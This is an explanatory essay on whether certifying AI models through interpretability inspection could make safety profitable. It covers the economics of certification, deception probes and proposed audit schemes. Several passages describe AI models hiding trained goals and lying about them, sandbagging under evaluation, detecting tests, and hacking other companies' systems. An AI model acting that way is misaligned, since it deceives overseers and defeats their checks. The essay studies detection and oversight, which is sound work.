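# Would certifying AI models by inspecting their internals create market incentives for safety?

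## What a certificate does, and what it means to inspect a model's internals

A certificate is a public statement by an outside body that a product or firm met a stated standard. Examples include the Energy Star label on efficient appliances in the United States and the ISO 9001 certificate, which suppliers show to corporate customers as evidence of orderly quality management. Some researchers and policymakers want something similar for AI models. Unusually, the certifying body would examine the computations inside the model as well as test what the model says and does. If buyers preferred certified models, developers would have a commercial reason to make their models safe, even where no law required it.

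This idea combines an economic argument that goes back to a 1970 paper about used cars with techniques from interpretability. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations.

### Why good sellers lose when buyers cannot tell

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, wanted to explain why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. He argued that an owner soon learns whether the car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, while a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who tends to keep it. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and the price drops again.

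A small calculation shows how this can stop all trade. Suppose that the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and that owners value a car at exactly its quality while buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars also refuse to sell, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay no more than about 0.56. In general, the cars on offer at a price *p* have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is always less than *p*, so no car sells at any price. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection, meaning that the deal on offer attracts the worse sellers most.

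Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge by the average, a seller who improves a product raises the average slightly and shares the reward with every competitor. An AI developer that pays for safety its customers cannot see is in roughly the same position.

If an honest inspector joins the same market and certifies every car of quality 1 or better and no others, the certified cars will have an average quality of 1.5. A buyer who knows nothing else about them will therefore pay up to 2.25. Their owners value them at 2 at most, so they all sell at any price between 2 and 2.25, while the uncertified cars remain unsold, as before. The certification premium is the extra revenue that a product earns because of its certificate, and it is the only incentive that a voluntary scheme offers by itself.

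Akerlof listed other institutions that serve a similar purpose, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and the licensing of doctors. He also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, which has bad effects of its own.

The analogy with cars is imperfect because AI developers know their models much less well than a car's owner knows the car. Developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of programming it line by line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how the models do most of what they do. An inspector of AI models would therefore often have to find out something that nobody knows yet, rather than pass on what the seller already knows, as a car inspector does.

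### Who does what in a certification scheme

Certification is most useful for qualities that buyers cannot judge by using the product. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, use two terms from the management literature for such qualities. Credence attributes, such as a bias that appears across thousands of users, become apparent only after many observations or at great cost. Outsiders cannot detect Potemkin attributes however long they watch, because only inside information reveals them. One example is how thoroughly a developer tested a model before release. A hidden goal that a model never acts on while observed also seems to be a Potemkin attribute.

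Several other things resemble a certificate. A rating places a product on a scale and lets buyers decide what score is good enough, whereas a certificate shows that the product met a fixed standard. An audit is an examination that may lead to a certificate, or only to a private report with no verdict. A licence is a government's permission to operate, so it changes what buyers can get rather than what they know. A firm's own disclosure, such as the safety report published with a new model, can hold far more detail than any certificate, but the firm chooses what to include. Self-certification, in which a firm declares that it meets the standard, has the same weakness, though Cihon and colleagues think audits and legal liability can sometimes make up for it.

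These categories overlap in practice. For example, a certificate that a government makes compulsory works much like a licence. Cihon and colleagues report that compulsory schemes get higher compliance, though voluntary ones sometimes achieve more for their cost.

A government, an industry body or the certifier itself writes the standard. The certifier examines the product and grants or refuses the certificate, although it may hand the examination to a separate assessor. In an example from Cihon and colleagues, a consulting firm assesses a corporation's AI system, a government agency certifies it, and consumers rely on the certificate. An accreditor may check and license the certifiers. In many schemes the applicant pays for the examination, rather than the buyers who depend on the result. If several certifiers compete, the applicant can also choose the one most likely to grant a pass, which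 is called certifier shopping.

Any certifier will sometimes fail a safe model or pass an unsafe one, and these two mistakes have very different effects. The true-pass rate is the share of safe models that a certifier passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of unsafe models that it passes. A certifier that passes every model has a true-pass rate of 100%, but its certificate is worthless because its false-pass rate is also 100%. Even an error-free certifier can fail to improve safety if the standard measures the wrong thing. Cihon and colleagues use the term "means-ends decoupling" for cases where firms meet the criteria without solving the problem that the criteria were meant to solve.

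### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns text into numbers and numbers back into text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how much each value counts in the next step. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the model predicts text well. The model's activations are the intermediate results it computes while processing a particular input.

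If an artificial neuron, one of the small units in such a network, receives the values 2 and 1 and has weights of 0.5 and −0.3, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. The weights stay the same for every user and every question, but the result, called an activation, would change with a different sentence. A large model has dozens of layers, each with thousands of these units. Anyone with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activity as well as the model's inputs and outputs, can read all these numbers, but they have no labels explaining what they represent.

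A behavioural test examines only what a model says and does, not its internals. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this may miss some dangerous behaviour, such as a model underperforming on purpose while under evaluation. This is why there is interest in inspecting a model's internals.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether some property is present. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for deception. They instructed Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. In both cases they gave it the same opening of a reply, such as "The blue whale is the...", cut off before the word that would make the sentence true or false. The visible reply was identical,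 so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction. They recorded the activations at one layer for about 200 facts and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart.

The result is a list of coefficients, one for each activation. To score a new reply, the probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient, then adds up the products and a constant to get *z*. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags any reply that scores above a chosen threshold. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compares such indicators to a car's "check engine" light. Like that light, they don't identify the fault, and they sometimes come on when nothing is wrong. Natarajan and colleagues note that an earlier probe of this type sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

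*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that shows most clearly what a probe can add to a behavioural test. It used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, but researchers had trained the goal into one of them, so its denial is a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and nobody could tell from the words alone which denial was the lie. A probe reading the activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If each transcript were a model applying for a certificate and the probe were the only test, 6% of the lying models would pass (the false-pass rate), as would 97% of the honest ones (the true-pass rate). Results this good are not typical. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that other probes did far worse on models trained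 to lie than on models told to lie.

It is also unclear what a probe could find, even in principle. Detection would be easiest if a model had one internal signal that had to switch on whenever it lied. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with a toy model that is a huge lookup table of stored replies. The table could output any number of falsehoods, and it is hard to see what a probe should detect inside it.

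To build a probe, someone has to choose what it should detect and collect labelled examples of it. A feature dictionary is meant to list whatever the model represents, without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. Individual neurons seemed to be poor entries for such a list because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each one over many neurons and using only a few concepts at a time.

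A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network meant to undo this packing. It converts the activations into a far longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. The activations **h** are approximately *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + ..., where each **d** is a fixed pattern of activations (a feature) and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it might mean.

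In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on sale, and found features for San Francisco, the scientist Rosalind Franklin and the element lithium. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Greek text. The case for using a dictionary has since weakened somewhat, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's own neurons can give an equally sparse description.

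A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer, so researchers use circuit tracing to follow how one feature influences the next. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then used them to arrive at Austin, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

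That replacement is a case of steering, which means deliberately changing activations to see how the output changes. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up, which the public could talk to for 24 hours. Steering matters for inspection because a probe finds only correlations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe may pick up activations that have no effect on what the model does. An examiner who suspected a false denial could use a probe to flag it, trace which features fed into the answer, and turn those features down to see whether the answer changed.

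Inspecting a model's internals requires white-box access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and apply the tools released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which Anthropic says only partly reveal a model's internal steps. An outside certifier can inspect a closed model only if the developer grants access.

### From an inspection to an incentive

Any of these tools can make safety profitable only if five conditions are all met: the inspection is accurate, the certifier is honest, the standard is strict, buyers respond to the certificate, and the developer gains more than safety costs. A probe that never errs does not help if the certifier depends on the applicant's fees and ignores the result. An accurate and honest certifier can still apply a standard so easy that every model passes. If every car in Akerlof's market were stamped in this way, buyers still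 could not tell good cars from bad ones, and sales would stop again.

It is also uncertain whether buyers would pay extra for a safer model. Someone who buys a bad used car bears the loss, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model may fall on people who never bought it, and customers have less reason to pay for their protection. Even where customers do pay extra, the developer's incentive depends on how much safety adds to its expected revenue compared with what safety costs. If a developer expects to get the certificate whether or not it makes its model safer, the certificate gives it no financial reason to do so.

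## Who proposes to certify AI models, and on what evidence

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside examination of AI, all in the United States. Such proposals differ on whether an examiner should pass or fail a model, a product built on it, or the company that made it. They also differ on whether the examiner must look inside the model. Two papers by researchers make this the core of the examination, and a third requires it only at its two highest levels. Neither the main bill in Congress nor the accord that six companies signed with the White House requires it, though the bill would allow it.

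### Interpretability as the main evidence

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, make the most direct case for inspection. Auditors, certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers need evidence that an outsider can check. Developers mostly make models safer by rewarding good answers in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's replies and training favours the kind they prefer. Sengupta and colleagues object that this changes a model's answers without showing how it arrives at them, so a model could give approved answers while pursuing another aim.

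Sengupta and colleagues also distrust many existing explanations. SHAP, a popular tool, estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, but a developer can manipulate its results so that harmless inputs seem to matter when the model really relies on a sensitive one, such as race. Sengupta and colleagues want evidence from interventions instead, and one of their main examples is activation patching. An examiner runs the model on a prompt it answers correctly and saves the activations, then runs it on an altered prompt it gets wrong, copying one component's saved activations into this second run. If this restores the correct answer, that component carries information the answer depends on.

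A certifier would repeat a standard set of interventions on every new version of a model, to check that the parts responsible for safe behaviour still work the same way. Another certifier could rerun the interventions and should get the same result. An insurer could use similar tests to see how easily a safety-critical circuit fails. A buyer could require a vendor to trace important decisions to particular circuits.

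This scheme would certify the model and, to a large extent, its design. Sengupta and colleagues want developers to build models out of separable modules, limit how many concepts each unit represents, and keep unalterable records of internal states for auditors. They accept that these constraints reduce capability somewhat. The certification premium would therefore have to be higher, to cover the sales a developer loses by offering a weaker model as well as the price of the inspection.

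The paper makes its argument without experiments and sets no pass mark. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching takes a lot of computing and expert labour, and that such tools do not yet scale to the most capable models. Anthropic had already traced some circuits in Claude by then, so tools of this general kind do run on commercial models, but covering more than a small part of what the model does is much harder. Sengupta and colleagues also note that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and they warn of "explanation theater", a persuasive account that collapses under scrutiny, which could win a certificate for an unsafe model. They suggest starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models.

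*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out eight requirements for an audit of a model's internal computations. Experts in the field where the model will be used define what counts as safe. Technical auditors find the circuits responsible for the behaviour and confirm that they have the right ones. The explanation must make sense in the experts' own terms and include an estimate of how much of the behaviour it covers. If someone corrects a fault, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

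Suppose a hospital wants a diagnostic model that never gives less weight to a symptom because of the patient's sex. Doctors would define the forbidden influence, and auditors would search for the circuits that carry it. If the circuits they found explained 80% of the model's diagnoses, the bias might still lie in the unexamined 20%.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot find circuits automatically at scale, and they cannot translate circuits faithfully into the experts' terms with a figure for coverage. These failures matter commercially because specialists have to repeat slow manual work for each new version of a model, and neither the buyer nor the certifier knows how much a pass is worth without a coverage figure.

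### Four levels of assurance for a whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose auditing the company that makes the models. An audit of one model can find that a company's main product is well controlled and miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally. A developer can also loosen a safety filter a week after the auditors leave, or protect its public service well while leaving the weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

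They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give, not how safe the company is. In principle, an auditor could conclude with high confidence at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The table gives their estimates from January 2026. The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

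| Level | Length | Access to models | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning and its scores for possible next words | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial ("gray-box") access to key systems, with some use of internals | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
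| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, plus checks on the hardware | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Full inspection of internals is first required at AAL-3, where auditors carry out comprehensive interpretability research. At AAL-2, they use internals for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for developers of the most advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The audits they want soon could therefore be done with little interpretability research.

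At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, auditors work for months and can detect carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but a company that set out to deceive them might still succeed. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is modeled on how arms-control treaties are verified and should expose even fairly small hidden training runs. That could matter if the United States and China ever agreed on safety rules.

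Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. They give three reasons, none of them mainly about how hard it is to read a neural network. One is that auditors cannot easily tell whether they have seen everything. An employee could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor with a perfect probe would learn nothing about a model the company never disclosed. Compute accounting could help by tracking what a company's chips were doing, so that no large training run goes unexplained. Whistleblower bounties might also help.

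Secrecy is another obstacle because competitors and foreign governments want to steal the weights and training records that auditors want to see. Auditors could work on the company's premises after background checks. Cryptography may eventually help more. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but these proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of a different system that keeps both the tests and the model confidential, but the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

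A model can also change soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after a material change, but experts have not agreed how large a change must be to count as material. Even a successful AAL-3 audit could miss "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques", so it would not fully answer the question that interpretability researchers hope to settle.

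Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that could gain work from audits, such as Apollo Research, which tests models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products. They nonetheless doubt that customers alone will create enough demand. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing products, and others may gain in the short term from cutting corners.

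### Certifying outcomes instead of models

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council, argue for certifying deployed systems rather than models. The same model might help patients in one hospital and harm them in another with different staff, software and supervision. Under their proposal, an independent body would certify each system and keep examining it, based on its effects on people. The higher grades would require evidence of benefit, such as fairer access to a service, as well as an absence of harm.

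The certifier would look at how the developer collected data and trained the model, how the system works where it is used, who monitors it, and what redress people have when it fails. None of this requires white-box access. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think much of the evidence already exists in companies' test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise it and have outsiders verify it.

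They also scored ten existing AI laws, standards and labels. They rated only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving the market a signal. Six gave no signal, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The scores are their own judgements, but suggest that a scheme can be thorough without helping a firm's sales.

Certifying outcomes avoids the problem of a firm meeting every technical criterion while its product still does harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also stress that capable models increasingly detect behavioural tests and adjust their behaviour. Certifying outcomes avoids this weakness too, but the weakness is equally a reason to inspect internals.

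Outcome records work best for harms that happen often. If a system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in any one deployment over a year, the chance of a year with no disasters across *n* independent deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. After a year without disasters across 10,000 deployments, a certifier could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about three disasters a year at the same scale. Real deployments are also not independent, because copies of one model share its faults. And a model that would pursue a hidden goal only when a rare chance arose could build up an excellent record until then.

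### Private verifiers with a government licence

A voluntary certificate depends on developers choosing to apply for it. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator of their choice. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. The government would also supervise the regulators and could withdraw a licence.

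Competition among certifiers is supposed to produce better methods faster than a government agency could. It also encourages developers to seek out lenient certifiers, so much depends on whether the government notices and acts when a certifier is too lenient.

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) apply this idea to AI developers. Fathom spent two years developing the IVO approach, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes how the approach reached Congress. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot, and California legislators have considered a related bill, SB 813. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have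 licensed the IVOs under that draft.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework if it has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If it has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, it must also retain an IVO. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, explains that the auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework is good enough.

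An IVO would therefore assess the company, as in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. The IVO would have to decide whether the company reduces risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The bill's rules for auditors and IVOs do not require them to inspect a model's internals, and do not mention weights. Elsewhere, the bill mentions weights mainly as something developers must protect from theft. Developers must give an IVO access to staff, records, "systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. An IVO could argue that this includes white-box access, and a developer could dispute it. Much would depend on the IVO's own plan, because each applicant for a licence proposes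 its methods and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. The Under Secretary must also revoke a licence if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete, so better interpretability tools could become compulsory in practice without a new law.

The IVO must report at least every six months. The developer then has two weeks to describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. Developers that break the verification rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

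Since every very large developer would need an IVO, having one would not set a safer company apart from its competitors. Any certification premium would have to come from differences between the IVOs' reports. Developers must publish the reports, but they may first remove material to protect trade secrets, security and their own methods of preventing risk.

The bill went to committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. If it became law, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year from the licensing of the first available IVO to retain one. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the rules took the full 180 days, the deadline for developers would fall in mid-2028 or later.

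Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government itself examine each developer from the outset by testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. Only the government would impose binding consequences. Private verifiers accredited by the government could add to its examinations later.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would require the organisations that apply for licences to devise these methods themselves and persuade the Under Secretary that they work.

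### An industry body and a voluntary accord

Another option under discussion is an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that basic questions about the AI version remain open, including how to finance it and whether each lab could decide how much access to give. If labs were free to refuse, the body could not insist on inspecting their models' internals.

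The measure closest to taking effect is a voluntary accord on AI safety that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). At the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

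This is an odd safety standard, because the developer's intentions define it. A system could work as its designers intended and still be dangerous to the public. But the standard could also be very demanding. If training accidentally gave a model a hidden goal, the model would clearly not be working as intended, and its answers alone might never reveal this. An auditor who took the wording seriously would have good reason to ask for white-box access.

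The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published five commitments (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, the companies hire their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the commitments mentions access to weights or activations, or requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Without published findings, buyers would have no certificate to respond to.

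## When a certificate pays for the safety behind it

A developer deciding whether to make its model safer has to compare the cost with the extra revenue it can expect. Let *V* be the total extra amount per year that its customers would pay for a model they knew to be safe rather than one they knew to be unsafe. Assume they pay in proportion to their confidence, so that a model they think is 60% likely to be safe earns an extra 0.6*V*. Let *s* be the true-pass rate and *f* the false-pass rate. Let *m*₁ be the probability customers assign to a certified model being safe, and *m*₀ the probability they assign to an uncertified model being safe.

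### The reward for being safe

Suppose that every developer applies for a certificate. A safe model passes with probability *s* and then earns *m*₁*V*. Otherwise it fails and earns *m*₀*V*. An unsafe model faces the same two outcomes, but passes with probability *f*. Subtracting the unsafe model's expected revenue from the safe model's gives the reward for being safe:

(*s* − *f*) × *V* × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

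A developer invests in safety only if this exceeds the cost of doing so. The certifier's fee doesn't affect this decision, because every applicant pays it whether its model is safe or not.

The error rates determine both how much safety improves a developer's chance of passing and what sensible buyers conclude from a pass. If a share π of all models is safe, Bayes' rule gives the share of passing models that are safe as *m*₁ = π*s*/(π*s* + (1 − π)*f*), and the share of failing models that are safe as *m*₀ = π(1 − *s*)/(π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

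| Share of models that are safe | *s* | *f* | *m*₁ | *m*₀ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64*V* |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12*V* |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.12*V* |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.25*V* |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.25*V* |

Suppose *V* is $100 million a year and safety costs $30 million. When half of all models are safe, a fairly accurate certifier creates a reward of $64 million, so the investment pays. If the certifier passes 60% of unsafe models, the reward drops to $12 million and the investment no longer pays. The reward is also $12 million if the certifier passes only 40% of safe models, because buyers know that many of the models it rejects are safe.

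The reward also shrinks as more models become safe. If 950 of 1,000 models are safe, the accurate certifier fails 95 safe models and 45 unsafe ones. Because most failures are then mistakes, buyers penalize a failed model only slightly, and a developer that cuts corners loses little. With these numbers, investing in safety stops being profitable once about 94% of models are safe. It is also unprofitable while fewer than about 6% are, since most certificates then belong to unsafe models that passed by mistake and buyers discount them heavily. A market that starts below 6% will stay there unless something other than the certificate gives the first developers a reason to invest. An error-free certifier would avoid both problems, because *m*₁ would be 1, *m*₀ would be 0, and the reward would be the whole of *V* however many models were safe.

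*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula, in which buyers need not pay in proportion to their confidence. In the paper's main example, more confident buyers also buy more, so revenue rises with the square of their confidence. A hospital might behave like this if it tried a doubtful model in one ward but used a trusted one everywhere. If revenue rises this way, the reward when 95% of models are safe is 0.42*V* instead of 0.25*V*. But a certifier with a false-pass rate of 0.6 still creates a reward of only about 0.10*V* when half are safe.

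### When developers can stay silent

The assumption that every developer applies fits a compulsory scheme, such as the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the largest developers retain an IVO. In a voluntary scheme, a developer can decline to apply, so the reward depends on what buyers infer when it does.

In theory, buyers should assume the worst about a developer that refuses inspection. Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, and each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If all of them keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 3. The developer with a 5 does better by publishing its score. The average among the others is then 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes too, followed by the developers with a 3 and a 2. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. *Quality Disclosure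 and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. If the argument held for AI, refusing an inspection would look as bad as failing one, and governments would have little need to make inspections compulsory.

A certification fee can help by keeping unsafe developers from applying. Suppose that half of all models are safe, the certifier is fairly accurate (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1), and buyers cannot tell whether an uncertified developer failed or never applied. If only safe developers apply, every certified model is safe, while an uncertified one has a 9% chance of being safe because the certifier wrongly fails a tenth of safe models. The certificate is therefore worth about $91 million. Before the fee, a safe developer has a 90% chance of passing and expects to gain $82 million by applying, while an unsafe developer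 expects to gain only $9 million. Any fee between those two amounts will deter unsafe developers and still leave safe ones with a reason to apply.

The drawback is that only safe developers now pay the fee, which reduces their reward for safety. A $10 million fee leaves a reward of $72 million, more than the $64 million available when everyone applies. A $60 million fee leaves $22 million, too little to cover the cost of safety. If the false-pass rate is 0.6, the fee has to exceed $55 million to keep unsafe developers out, which leaves at most $27 million. The "several million dollars a year" that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their two highest levels of audit would be too low to deter any developer in this example.

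Unravelling often fails in practice. Dranove and Jin describe a study in which Alan Mathios found that many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the label until an American law required it. The fattiest dressings then lost a significant share of their sales, so shoppers had evidently not been assuming the worst about unlabelled bottles. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, chose to publish quality scores through the industry's main accrediting body. Cost doesn't explain this, because some of those that didn't publish had been assessed and then told the accreditor to keep their results private.

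Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to show private information to others, who then guessed what it was. The senders showed good news and hid bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of AI models may get very little such feedback, especially about rare disasters.

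Gullible buyers can reduce a safe developer's reward. If buyers in the example assumed that any uncertified model had the average 50% chance of being safe, that reward would fall from $82 million to $45 million, before the fee.

Unravelling also requires sellers to know their own quality, which AI developers often don't. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers have no information, those with bad results can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Suppose that safety scores range evenly from 0 to 1 and that half of developers have had their models inspected. Buyers will then value a silent developer's model at about 0.41, and every inspected developer with a lower score will stay silent. With 90% of developers inspected, those that score below 0.24 can still do this. Forcing developers to publish what they find only partly solves the problem, because a developer that must publish every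 result may decide not to look. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects for this reason.

They list several other reasons for silence that could apply to AI. When two firms dominate a market, both may prefer to disclose nothing, because a clear comparison of quality can start a price war. A firm that scores well today may worry that buyers will expect a score every year, including years when it does badly. Some disclosures also put customers off the whole industry. Cigarette makers avoided discussing long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others. An AI developer might hesitate to advertise that its model deceives users less often than rival models do.

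### What a certifier gains by revealing little

So far the certifier's accuracy has been a given, but a profit-maximising certifier can choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

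Celik and Strausz reconstruct the logic with an extreme case. Suppose developers know roughly how likely their models are to be safe, and these probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. With no certifier, buyers treat every model as average, and each developer earns an extra $50 million. A certifier now offers a certificate to anyone who pays just under $50 million, without examining the model. Buyers assume a developer without a certificate has the worst possible model, so almost every developer pays. Buyers then rightly treat certified models as average, and the certifier collects nearly all the extra revenue in the market. Since every applicant passes, *s* and *f* are both 1 and the reward for safety is zero.

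AI certification need not turn out this way. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that Lizzeri's market already worked efficiently without a certifier, so information could only redistribute money, and that his certifier could not charge different prices for different results. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) raises an objection that matters more for AI. If sellers can choose how good to make their product, they have no reason to improve it unless certification reveals something. A certifier then has a motive to be informative, because safer products can support higher fees. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, studied such a market and found that the certifier raised quality, but not to the level sellers would have chosen if buyers had known everything.

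Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. That result calls for some caution because competition also makes certifier shopping possible.

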